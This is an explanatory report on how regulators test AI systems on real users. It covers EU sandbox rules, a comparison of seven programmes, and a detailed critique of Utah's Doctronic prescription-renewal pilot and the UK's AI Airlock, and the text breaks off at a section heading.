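# What supervised live testing of AI has shown regulators

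## What a supervised live test is

A supervised live test is a trial of a product on real users, patients or transactions, in which a regulator sets the conditions and receives the results. Regulators in finance, health care and transport have used such trials for artificial intelligence (AI), including software that renews prescriptions and cars that drive themselves. A company can test an AI system in its own offices for months and still not know how it will behave with the public, and a regulator that waits for full release learns about faults after they have hurt people. The hope is that a small trial, with a human close at hand, finds those faults earlier and with less harm. Seven programmes now offer some evidence on whether it does, though much of what their organisers call live testing involved no real customers.

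Live tests usually take place inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under agreed conditions, sometimes with rules relaxed. But a firm can go through a sandbox without a live test, using only meetings, documents and old data.

In a staged deployment, an AI system gets more users or less human review each time it meets set conditions. The US state of Utah runs its medical AI pilots this way. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician ordinarily checks the tool's decisions before they take effect. The tool moves to lighter monitoring only after its agreement rate, the share of its decisions that reviewers judge right, reaches a numeric benchmark, and a company that misses the benchmark stays at its current stage.

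*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the sandbox to the UK's regulation of financial technology in 2016. That year the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, opened a sandbox in which companies could try new products on a limited number of real customers. Sandboxes have since appeared in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. Marcelin cites studies that found sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. Both are gains for companies and investors, and a regulator cannot learn from them how often the products failed the people who used them.

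That last question is harder to answer for AI than it was for a payment app. In 2025 the FCA consulted on a live-testing programme for AI and received 67 responses. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that almost all respondents pointed out that an AI system can give different results for identical inputs. Respondents also complained that suppliers update large models in ways the firms using them cannot see, so a test result may not apply to the version a firm is now using.

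### Six degrees of live testing

EU law's definition of "testing in real-world conditions", reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, covers temporary tests "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". This is too broad for comparing programmes because it does not distinguish a system whose answers go into a log file from one that pays out money on its own. This report therefore places each later case on the six-degree scale below, which orders tests by how far the system's output can go before a human checks it. The scale was created for this report, and no regulator uses it.

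Suppose a travel insurer wants an AI system to settle delayed-luggage claims of up to £200 each. About 2,000 claims arrive every month.

The lowest degree is the *expert workshop*. Claims handlers, a lawyer and the engineers discuss the design using invented cases, such as a claimant who is fifteen or a receipt in Thai. They may well discover that nobody has decided who is responsible for a wrongful refusal, or that the system has no route for escalation (passing a case to a human instead of deciding it). They cannot produce an error rate, and they will miss any fault that nobody in the room thinks of.

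Testing on *recorded or synthetic data* lets the insurer start measuring how often the system makes errors. It runs the system on 2,000 of last year's claims, or on artificial claims that resemble them, and might find that the system misreads handwritten receipts far more often than printed ones. But last year's decisions include mistakes, so some of the answers used to check the system are wrong, and artificial claims contain only the oddities that their maker put in. The people who filed the old claims were also writing to a human, so the records don't show how claimants might try to get money out of a machine.

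*Shadow running* means that the system processes this morning's real claims while the insurer merely stores its outputs. The handlers decide as usual, without seeing them. Faults now turn up that no archive contains: a new phone app uploads photographs sideways, or an airline has changed its claim form. The second of these is an example of drift, a change in a system's performance over time because its inputs, its users or the model itself have changed. Respondents to the FCA called drift a live issue, and many said that all AI models have weaknesses that escape testing and surface in operation. (52 of the 67 respondents were consultancies, technology suppliers and other bodies that the FCA does not regulate, and they were giving opinions, so this is a hypothesis for the later cases and no more.)

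Shadow running has two limits. It does not show how claimants react to a refusal, because no claimant receives one. And when the system and the handler disagree, the comparison alone does not show which of them was wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly addresses the second problem by telling companies to publish the rate at which human reviewers disagree with the AI next to a measured rate at which they disagree with one another.

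The next degree is *live with prior review*, where a human approves each output before it takes effect. Our insurer's handler sees the proposed decision, changes it if necessary and sends it. Real claimants receive the letters, so the insurer learns whether they understand them and how they reply. However, the handler's involvement distorts two key figures, the system's safety record and its rate of agreement with handlers. Errors that the handler catches do no harm, so a clean safety record is partly due to the handler. And a handler who sees "approve" on the screen, with forty more claims waiting, may approve a claim they would have refused without the suggestion. A 98% agreement rate is therefore weaker evidence under prior review than in shadow running, where the handler never sees the system's answer.

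Under *live with later review of every case*, the system pays or refuses claims at once, and a handler reviews all of the previous day's decisions. An error can now harm someone before anyone notices. The insurer learns how long mistakes last and whether it can undo them. It also learns how people behave once they know that a machine decides. If people hear that the system pays within seconds on a photographed receipt for under £50, claims for £49 will multiply. A handler who checks every case will still miss what the file doesn't reveal, such as a well-forged receipt.

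The highest degree is *live with sampled review*. The handler checks one claim in twenty, which is close to how a company would run the system permanently. This is the only degree that shows the insurer whether its monitoring works when nobody checks every claim. Sampling can miss rare errors. If the system wrongly settles one claim in 1,000, it makes two such errors a month, and a random sample of 100 claims has only about a 10% chance of containing either of them. Complaints will reveal some wrongful refusals, but few people complain about a wrongful payment.

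A test can rank high on the scale and still be poor. Two thousand recorded claims give a much better estimate of the error rate than thirty live ones, and a programme that goes straight to sampled review misses easier chances to find obvious faults. The scale also leaves out the number of cases and who counted the errors, both of which matter a good deal later on.

### What the regulator offers and what it gets

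The least a regulator can offer is advice. Respondents to the FCA wanted "regulatory comfort", such as individual guidance that would remove some of the legal risk of trying something new. A waiver goes further. Utah's office can adjust or suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time, provided that the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. The initial term is at most twelve months, with up to two extensions of twelve months each. The regulator can also limit penalties. Utah's options include a cap on fines, perhaps 30 days to fix a breach, and a "safe harbour", which protects a company from state enforcement as long as it keeps to the negotiated terms. The company remains liable to the people it harms under all of these arrangements, and Utah patients can still sue for malpractice.

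In return, the regulator gets information and control. Before signing an agreement, Utah's office asks for a demonstration version of the product that its staff can try to break. Afterwards, the company sends data every month and a fuller report every quarter, with a public version. State law requires the office to audit participants during an agreement, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

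Most of the figures still come from the company, though Utah's office says that it verifies the key ones, giving priority to those on safety. In its annual report, the company summarizes the safety of its own pilot and can also request an extension or a change in the law, so it has an obvious reason to present the year's results favorably.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made sandboxes a requirement for member states rather than an option for regulators. Article 57 requires each country to set up at least one national AI sandbox, alone or jointly, or to take part in an existing one with equivalent coverage. Under the current wording, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan and the authority gives guidance. The authority can suspend testing if it reveals a significant risk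 that nobody can mitigate. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

At the end of the test, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. Bodies that later check the product must take that report "positively into account", which gives companies a reason to join. The public may never see the report, because publication needs the explicit agreement of both the company and the authority. Authorities must publish at least extracts of their own annual reports, which cover incidents and lessons learnt, so outsiders are more likely to see these summaries than individual exit reports.

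Article 60 deals with real-world tests outside a sandbox. It applies to high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as policing and border control and for certain AI in regulated products. The conditions, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya sets them out in *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, are fairly strict:

- The national authority that polices products on the market must approve a testing plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not allow tacit approval.
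- The test may last six months, and the company may extend it by six more if it gives notice and reasons.
- Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without a reason. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would defeat the test.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it unannounced.
- The company must report serious incidents, and must suspend or end the test if it cannot mitigate them at once.
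- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs.

The last condition limits how far up the scale a test can go the most. Reviewing an insurer's refusal later causes little difficulty, because the insurer can reverse it the next morning. But a patient who has swallowed a tablet can't undo it, so a test involving medication would seem to need a human's approval first.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both articles. It extended Article 60 to AI in a first group of regulated products, which includes medical devices and toys. For a second group, which includes cars and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets member states write their own frameworks for real-world testing. Those frameworks must carry over most of the conditions of Article 60, but they need not require that outputs be reversible. The omission is probably unavoidable for vehicles in traffic,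 but it leaves some of the machines whose mistakes are hardest to undo without that safeguard.

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running, but the same regulation extended the deadline to 2 August 2027 (as of December 2026). Few were close to ready. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain, of 27 countries, had a sandbox in operation. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's detailed rules for running the sandboxes were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data-protection authority, the EDPS (2026), commented on them.

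The start dates for the obligations on high-risk systems have also moved, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to a Council statement in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months to test stand-alone systems before the obligations apply. On 4 December 2026, member states also agreed a non-binding recommendation setting out common principles for sandboxes in general, The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

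### The seven programmes

The table gives the degree that best fits most of each programme's testing. California's placement is approximate because a safety driver corrects the system while it acts, whereas a reviewer at a desk corrects it before it acts.

| Programme | Sector | Dates | Systems | Degree of live testing | Who reported the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, prescription renewals | Health | First pilot: October 2025 to October 2026, before any extension | 3 pilots | Live with prior review, then lighter review if the state approves | Companies, with state audits |
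| UK medicines regulator, AI Airlock | Medical devices | From 2024 | About a dozen, in two rounds | Mostly expert workshop and recorded or synthetic data | Regulator |
| Hong Kong, generative AI sandbox | Banking | From 2024 | More than 40 uses, in two rounds | Mostly recorded or synthetic data | Regulator, drawing on the banks' tests |
| UK FCA, AI Live Testing | Finance | From October 2025 | Two groups of about 5–10 firms planned | Live, with the degree varying by firm | FCA, which has promised an evaluation |
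| Singapore, outside testers | Several | 2025 | 17 in the pilot | Mostly recorded or synthetic data, on applications in use | Organisers and testers |
| European data-protection and AI Act sandboxes | Several | Spain's from 2025 | 12 in Spain's | Mostly expert workshop | Regulators |
| California, driverless cars | Transport | From 2014 | Several companies' fleets | Close to prior review with a safety driver; later review without one | Companies, in filings to the state |

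## Utah: an AI system that renews prescriptions

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by answering an AI system's questions on a website and paying $4. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs the system under an agreement with the state. The plan is for the system to eventually send most renewals to the pharmacy before a doctor has looked at them. In about August 2026, the date of the last clear report, a doctor still approved each one. The results so far therefore seem to come from a live test in which doctors approved renewals first, while most of the criticism concerns what happens once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance.

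### What the state agreed to

The state signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* in October 2025, more than two months before it announced the pilot. The contract lasts twelve months and covers 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. The system may grant 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a human clinician has already written. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs as a precaution. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also lists painkillers among the exclusions, but ibuprofen, naproxen and ketorolac are all eligible, so the exclusion can only apply to some painkillers.

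American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state had to promise not to enforce several of its own rules. Its licensing division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a doctor who is named as the prescriber on a renewal but had no other part in it and no direct contact with the patient. Companies that treat patients remotely must normally keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, but Doctronic is exempt from this rule. Federal law and privacy law still apply.

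Physician review is supposed to become lighter over three phases. In phase one, a licensed physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians check the next 1,000 renewals after the fact. In phase three, they review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

Sources differ on how long phase one lasts. The signed agreement says it covers the first 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, which would total 2,250 reviews because the list has nine classes. The agreement names quantities to measure, including the agreement rate, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach before it leaves phase one. Utah's later agreement with another company, Legion Health, does set one.

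### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. She opens Doctronic's website, where the company must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain to the state. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. The agreement says Doctronic pays for that check, but according to Medical Economics, the company says its $4 fee covers verifying identity and retrieving records.

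She then photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the drug and the dose from the label and checks that the name is hers. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If her doctor has raised the dose since she got that bottle, the label and the Surescripts record conflict, and the system must escalate the case.

If nothing conflicts, the chatbot interviews her. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It goes through her allergies and other medicines, and asks whether her health has changed and whether she has had the blood tests that people on the drug should have. It relies solely on her answers for much of this information. She can ask for a human at any point.

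The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates. Doctronic also promised that a large language model (LLM) would automatically check every conversation. An LLM is an AI model trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt.

In phase one, a physician must approve the system's recommendation before the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy. The prescription is marked as the work of an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor. If the system escalates the case instead, the patient can have a free video visit with a physician.

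### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and in total at least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

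The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

The 97% has become the pilot's headline number, although it is based on an easier question than the 91%. Doctronic publicly quotes the 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and a blog post that Human Progress republished cited it in calling the results "very reasonable".

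At these rates, the system would recommend renewal in 720 of every 1,000 cases. The first physician would approve 655 of those and want more information on the other 65. The second physician would approve about 43 of the 65, leaving about 22 that neither would sign. The 91% figure (655 of 720) is an estimate of how often a single doctor would sign what the AI proposes. The 97% figure (698 of 720) is an estimate of how often at least one of two doctors would sign.

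The second physician sees only cases where the first disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the 655 recommendations that the first physician approved. If a second physician had objected to 9% of those, the same rate at which the first objected overall, both doctors would have agreed with the AI on only about 83% of recommendations. This hypothetical figure shows how much the 97% depends on which cases are reviewed again. The 91% is the better figure for comparison with an ordinary doctor's practice, where one doctor decides.

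The choice also affects whether the system appears to err on the side of caution, as the state believes it does. In the same 1,000 cases, 87 escalations were overcautious. That is about four times the 22 recommendations that both physicians turned down, which suggests a very cautious system, but only about a third more than the 65 that the first physician wouldn't sign, which suggests a slightly cautious one.

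Utah officials claimed in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Utah's office asks companies to publish this comparison, and it would be good evidence for the system if two physicians had independently judged the same ordinary cases. But the five-month figures include second opinions only on disputed cases, where the second physician usually overruled the first. Doctors evidently disagree a lot about borderline renewals, but how often they disagree about other renewals is unknown.

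All the agreement rates have a more basic problem, which is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A physician can notice that a blood test is missing, as happened in some of the 9%. But if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the chatbot didn't draw it out, the physician would see a summary that seemed complete and approve the renewal, and the shared mistake would count as agreement.

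Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knows about the overcautious cases. The state's office has said it is in no hurry for the company to do this. If the company makes this change, the 91% agreement rate will apply only to the earlier version, and physicians should measure agreement again before anyone reduces their review.

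### Why 99% before launch and 91% after are not comparable

Doctronic's proposal to Utah, which forms part of the agreement, cited a much higher number from a study by Hayat and colleagues, who include both of the company's founders. They compared the AI's conclusions with those of clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of the visits, and the treatment plan aligned in 99.2%. They found no clinical hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source). Experts reviewed the visits where the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them.

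The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026) reported the founders' claim that their AI can renew prescriptions as well as doctors or better, but the study of 500 urgent care visits did not test this. Urgent care patients typically bring a new complaint and leave with a plan for the next few days. A renewal patient has taken the same tablet for years, and the danger is that something has changed since their last exam. The study also compared two plans for the same patient, whereas the pilot's physicians saw the AI's recommendation and decided whether they had enough information to sign it.

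"Aligned" must have been a fairly loose standard too. In at least 18% of visits, the plans matched even though the diagnoses didn't, presumably because several minor illnesses call for much the same treatment. So the fall from 99% to 91% doesn't show that the system got worse when used with real patients. Doctronic gave the state no pre-launch figure for renewals that would allow that comparison.

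### 2,317 requests and fewer than 600 renewals

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published the figures on 22 October 2026 under the headline "Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say". Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, there was a safety concern and both physicians disagreed with the AI.

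This appears to conflict with the May results. If the system recommends 72% of renewals and physicians clear 97% of those, 2,317 requests should yield about 1,600 renewals. The most likely explanation is that the 72% counts only patients who reached a decision, while the 2,317 includes people who gave up halfway, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list. "Completed by the AI" may also leave out renewals in which a doctor did part of the work. Either way, most requests did not end in the quick automated renewal the company advertises, and an analysis of old records could not have predicted how many people would drop out.

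The 13 rejections fit the earlier data better. They are a little over 2% of just under 600 renewals, close to the 3% that both physicians declined in the first five months. Doctronic says it has had no adverse events, though prior review is part of the reason. If the system made the same 13 mistakes in phase three, reviewing a sample of 5–10% would catch about one of them, after the prescription had gone out.

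### Which phase the pilot is in

The available reports all suggest that the pilot is still in its first phase, though nobody seems to have confirmed this since the summer. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after launch. Nonalgorithmic's November article describes the later phases only as part of the design.

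The volume of renewals supports this. There have been fewer than 600 across nine drug classes, an average of under 70 per class, far short of 250. At that pace, filling every class's quota would take almost three years, longer than the original term plus the single twelve-month extension the agreement allows. If the limit were 250 patients, phase one could have ended some time ago.

Doctronic's page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, is confusing on this point because it describes the later phases when it says that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal".

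The plan for phase two is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check on 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review each of the next 1,000 renewals. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the plan may have changed. If it has, Utah would go straight from prior review to sampling, without a period in which physicians review every case afterward.

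The original twelve months ended in late October 2026. The service still appeared to be open in November, so the state presumably granted the extension.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) was the first official body to object. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it complained that it had heard of the agreement only once the system was live. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board. The board members wrote that every refill needs a new clinical decision about whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. They warned that a patient who keeps refilling without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

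The state refused the board's request the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the system must escalate complicated cases and, above all, that a physician was approving every renewal. Officials said they would not start phase two until phase one had proved consistently safe. They also pointed out that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

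This is a good answer about phase one. But the board was mainly worried about the system renewing prescriptions on its own, and for that the state only promised to demand consistent safety, without giving a number.

Other doctors and patient advocates sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the state that renewal can't safely be treated as a low-risk administrative task, citing an article by Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about therapeutic monitoring and dose adjustment. Their concern applies here because the agreement doesn't allow the AI to change a dose. If a patient's blood pressure has dropped, a doctor can halve the tablet, but the AI has to recognise the problem and hand the patient over. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

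The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. A covering clinician may work through refill requests with little thought about each patient, although the office concedes that national data on how often this happens are limited. Patients who can't get a renewal may also stop taking the drug. Not taking medicines causes an estimated 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription.

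But the pilot has yet to show that it helps with this. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no robust evidence of benefit, because officials had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. They did have anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

Relations between the office and the board have since improved. They now have a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for further pilots. Perrone reported in July that the five people overseeing the refill programme were AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

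Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called Utah's approach a flawed playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He argued for a common set of standards that AI must meet before it practises, much as doctors must before they get a licence. The state's slides list a version of this idea, with a supervised "digital residency" for AI systems, among the models it wants to evaluate.

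### What the system cannot see

The most substantial argument is about health records. The AI checks which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled, but it doesn't routinely see the patient's file at the doctor's practice. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that this file may contain information missing from the pharmacy record, such as kidney and thyroid results, a note that a specialist has stopped the drug, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. The office added that these gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

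It then considered three policies. Option A would make a record compulsory, so Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's file or the patient agreed to a free video visit. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend one or the other, and the patient could decline both after giving a reason. Option C would change nothing.

The office chose B because it feared that A would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary-care provider. The office also argued that other parts of medicine operate with similar gaps. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and remote clinics renew drugs for patients whose files they have never seen.

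The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it sounds. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and is meant to last until the patient reaches the prescriber. Doctronic's renewal replaces that contact for up to 90 days. The office itself noted that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them.

The office's other main argument was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with its proposal, at the end of the same memo, to require laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone, which are all on the list. The list also includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the office had named kidney and thyroid results as useful information in the memo's opening pages.

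Jaiswal and colleagues, from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, made this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026. They wrote that public documents did not show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and Nonalgorithmic quotes them as saying, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". Utah's safeguards depend heavily on escalation. A rule such as "send the patient to a doctor if kidney function has fallen" cannot work if the system has no information about the patient's kidney function.

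The system asks patients about tests, and the need for new laboratory work was one of its reasons for escalating cases in the first five months. Asking works when a patient knows that a test is overdue, but it fails when a patient had the test, never heard that the result was abnormal and says everything is fine. Option B helps only patients who choose to share their file, so its value depends on what proportion do so. Publishing that proportion alongside the agreement rate would settle a good part of the dispute.

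### Who is liable

When a doctor renews a prescription by mistake, the patient can complain about a named person who is licensed and insured. Jaiswal and colleagues counted five parties in an automated renewal: the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, likewise criticised the contract for being unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

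Doctronic made matters worse by asserting in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service creates no doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which at $4 a renewal means $200.

The state objected to these clauses in its May memo. It wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and lift the cap on damages for claims arising from the pilot. The undated slides for the licensing board list updated terms among the pilot's improvements. But at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required patients to use individual arbitration. They may have read an older version, since journal articles take months to appear. If not, the update left the most important clauses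 unchanged.

The agreement preserves whatever legal remedies patients have, and the company says it holds a malpractice policy written for AI, both of which count in Doctronic's favour. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello told reporters that courts have not yet decided who is responsible in such cases, mostly because no one has brought them the question. She considers most of the drugs low risk and worries more about "scope creep", in which approval of one narrow use leads quickly to much wider ones. Doctronic has already said it hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe.

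Utah cannot waive federal rules, so federal law could still disrupt the arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's system falls under its authority. The company regards the system as part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the agency for permission.

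### Who checks the company's figures

Doctronic supplies the monthly reports to the state, which include a random sample of cases, and its own physicians judge the AI's recommendations. The company also used a published scale to grade the risk in the early disagreements between physicians and the AI, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". By about April, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

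The absence of reported incidents would be weak evidence of safety even if doctors had not reviewed the renewals first. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of. But a patient whose kidneys deteriorate over six months will probably see a local doctor, who may never learn that an AI renewed the tablets and has no duty to tell the company. Finding such cases would require following patients up or matching the renewals with hospital records.

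The state had started an independent review of the data by the summer. According to Nonalgorithmic, the review was still under way in the autumn, and ten volunteer clinicians were doing it rather than an official auditor. Volunteers can do this well if they see the full conversations and the patients' own medical files. If they see only what the AI collected, they will miss the same things as Doctronic's physicians.

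### What the state changed

Most of the corrections came from people who read the drug list and the terms of service. Clinical experts had removed several risky drugs from the list before launch but left in flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. Public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards prompted its removal. A workshop could have caught this error without involving patients. The live results drew attention to other issues, chiefly the overcautious escalations and the renewals for which a physician wanted more information.

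The office proposed most of the following changes in its May memo. The state's slides confirm the first change, the health-records requirement and the outside check in general terms. They mention the rules for individual drugs only as a clarified "process on certain drugs", so some of the details may not have taken effect.

- The state removed one drug from the list. The slides do not name it, but flecainide is the one whose removal the office had proposed.
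- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the system is to ask about bleeding, warning signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and to escalate if the patient answers yes to anything. The first renewal covers only 30 days. A physician must see the patient at around day 90 and review the case twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
- The system may not renew short courses of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone need a physician's visit by day 60 and one every quarter thereafter.
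- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, need a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.
- Doctronic must encourage patients to share their health records or book a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline.
- Outside reviewers check the data that the company reports.

Fierce Healthcare put the number of eligible drugs at 191 in the summer, one fewer than in the signed agreement.

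## Britain's medicines regulator: the AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked with more medical AI products than Utah has, but it has kept them much further from patients. Eleven products have gone through its sandbox, the AI Airlock, since 2024. None of the tests affected anyone's treatment, and only one clearly used live cases, in a shadow run of software that writes up consultations. The results therefore can't show how often these products hurt people. They are more useful for learning how to count a medical system's errors, because they show that the count depends heavily on how a company defines an error and on who or what does the counting.

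### How the Airlock works

The Airlock exists mainly to find gaps in the rules for medical devices, which lawmakers wrote for fixed, predictable products. It does not approve anything. Companies sign non-binding terms of engagement, and in exchange for their time they get frequent meetings with MHRA staff and advice from a committee of outside experts. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) mentions no waivers like Utah's.

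Each project has four stages. MHRA staff first learn how the product works and which rules apply to it, then write a test plan with the company. The company runs the tests while the staff look for gaps in laws and standards. Finally, the staff and the company write up the findings and recommend changes.

The tests take place in three settings. A simulation is an expert workshop. In virtual testing, the company runs the product on real or synthetic data in a computing environment. Real-world testing puts the product where clinicians would use it, such as a hospital, but nobody treats a patient based on its output. The term "real-world" is misleading, because the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026, updated in July) defines this testing as the use of retrospective or synthetic data.

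About 40 applicants competed for the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA chose five, but one became insolvent and did not finish. For phase 2, from April 2025 to March 2026, it chose seven of 51 applicants. Pilot applicants who wanted more than a workshop had to bring their own data and test environment. MHRA staff never saw the pilot's test datasets or the products' technical files. In phase 2, the companies again did all the virtual and real-world testing and the analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The figures below therefore come from the companies that make the products, though the regulator helped design the tests.

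| Product | Job | Round | Where testing took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips) | Writes the conclusion of a radiology report | Pilot | Recorded and synthetic reports |
| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers clinicians' questions from guidelines | Pilot | Set questions put by doctors; workshop |
| OncoFlow | Prepares cancer cases for team meetings | Pilot | Recorded reports; workshop |
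| FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Pilot | X-rays read at two hospitals, outside patient care; workshop |
| TORTUS | Writes notes and letters from consultations | Phase 2 | Simulated consultations; shadow running on live ones; workshop |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises patients' records at discharge | Phase 2 | Retrospective or synthetic data; workshop |
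| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Reads tissue slides for bowel cancer | Phase 2 | Retrospective or synthetic data; workshop |
| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Phase 2 | Workshop only |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | Phase 2 | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | Phase 2 | Workshop only |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Coach weight-loss patients and check the coaching | Phase 2 | Workshop only |

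### SmartGuideline, step by step

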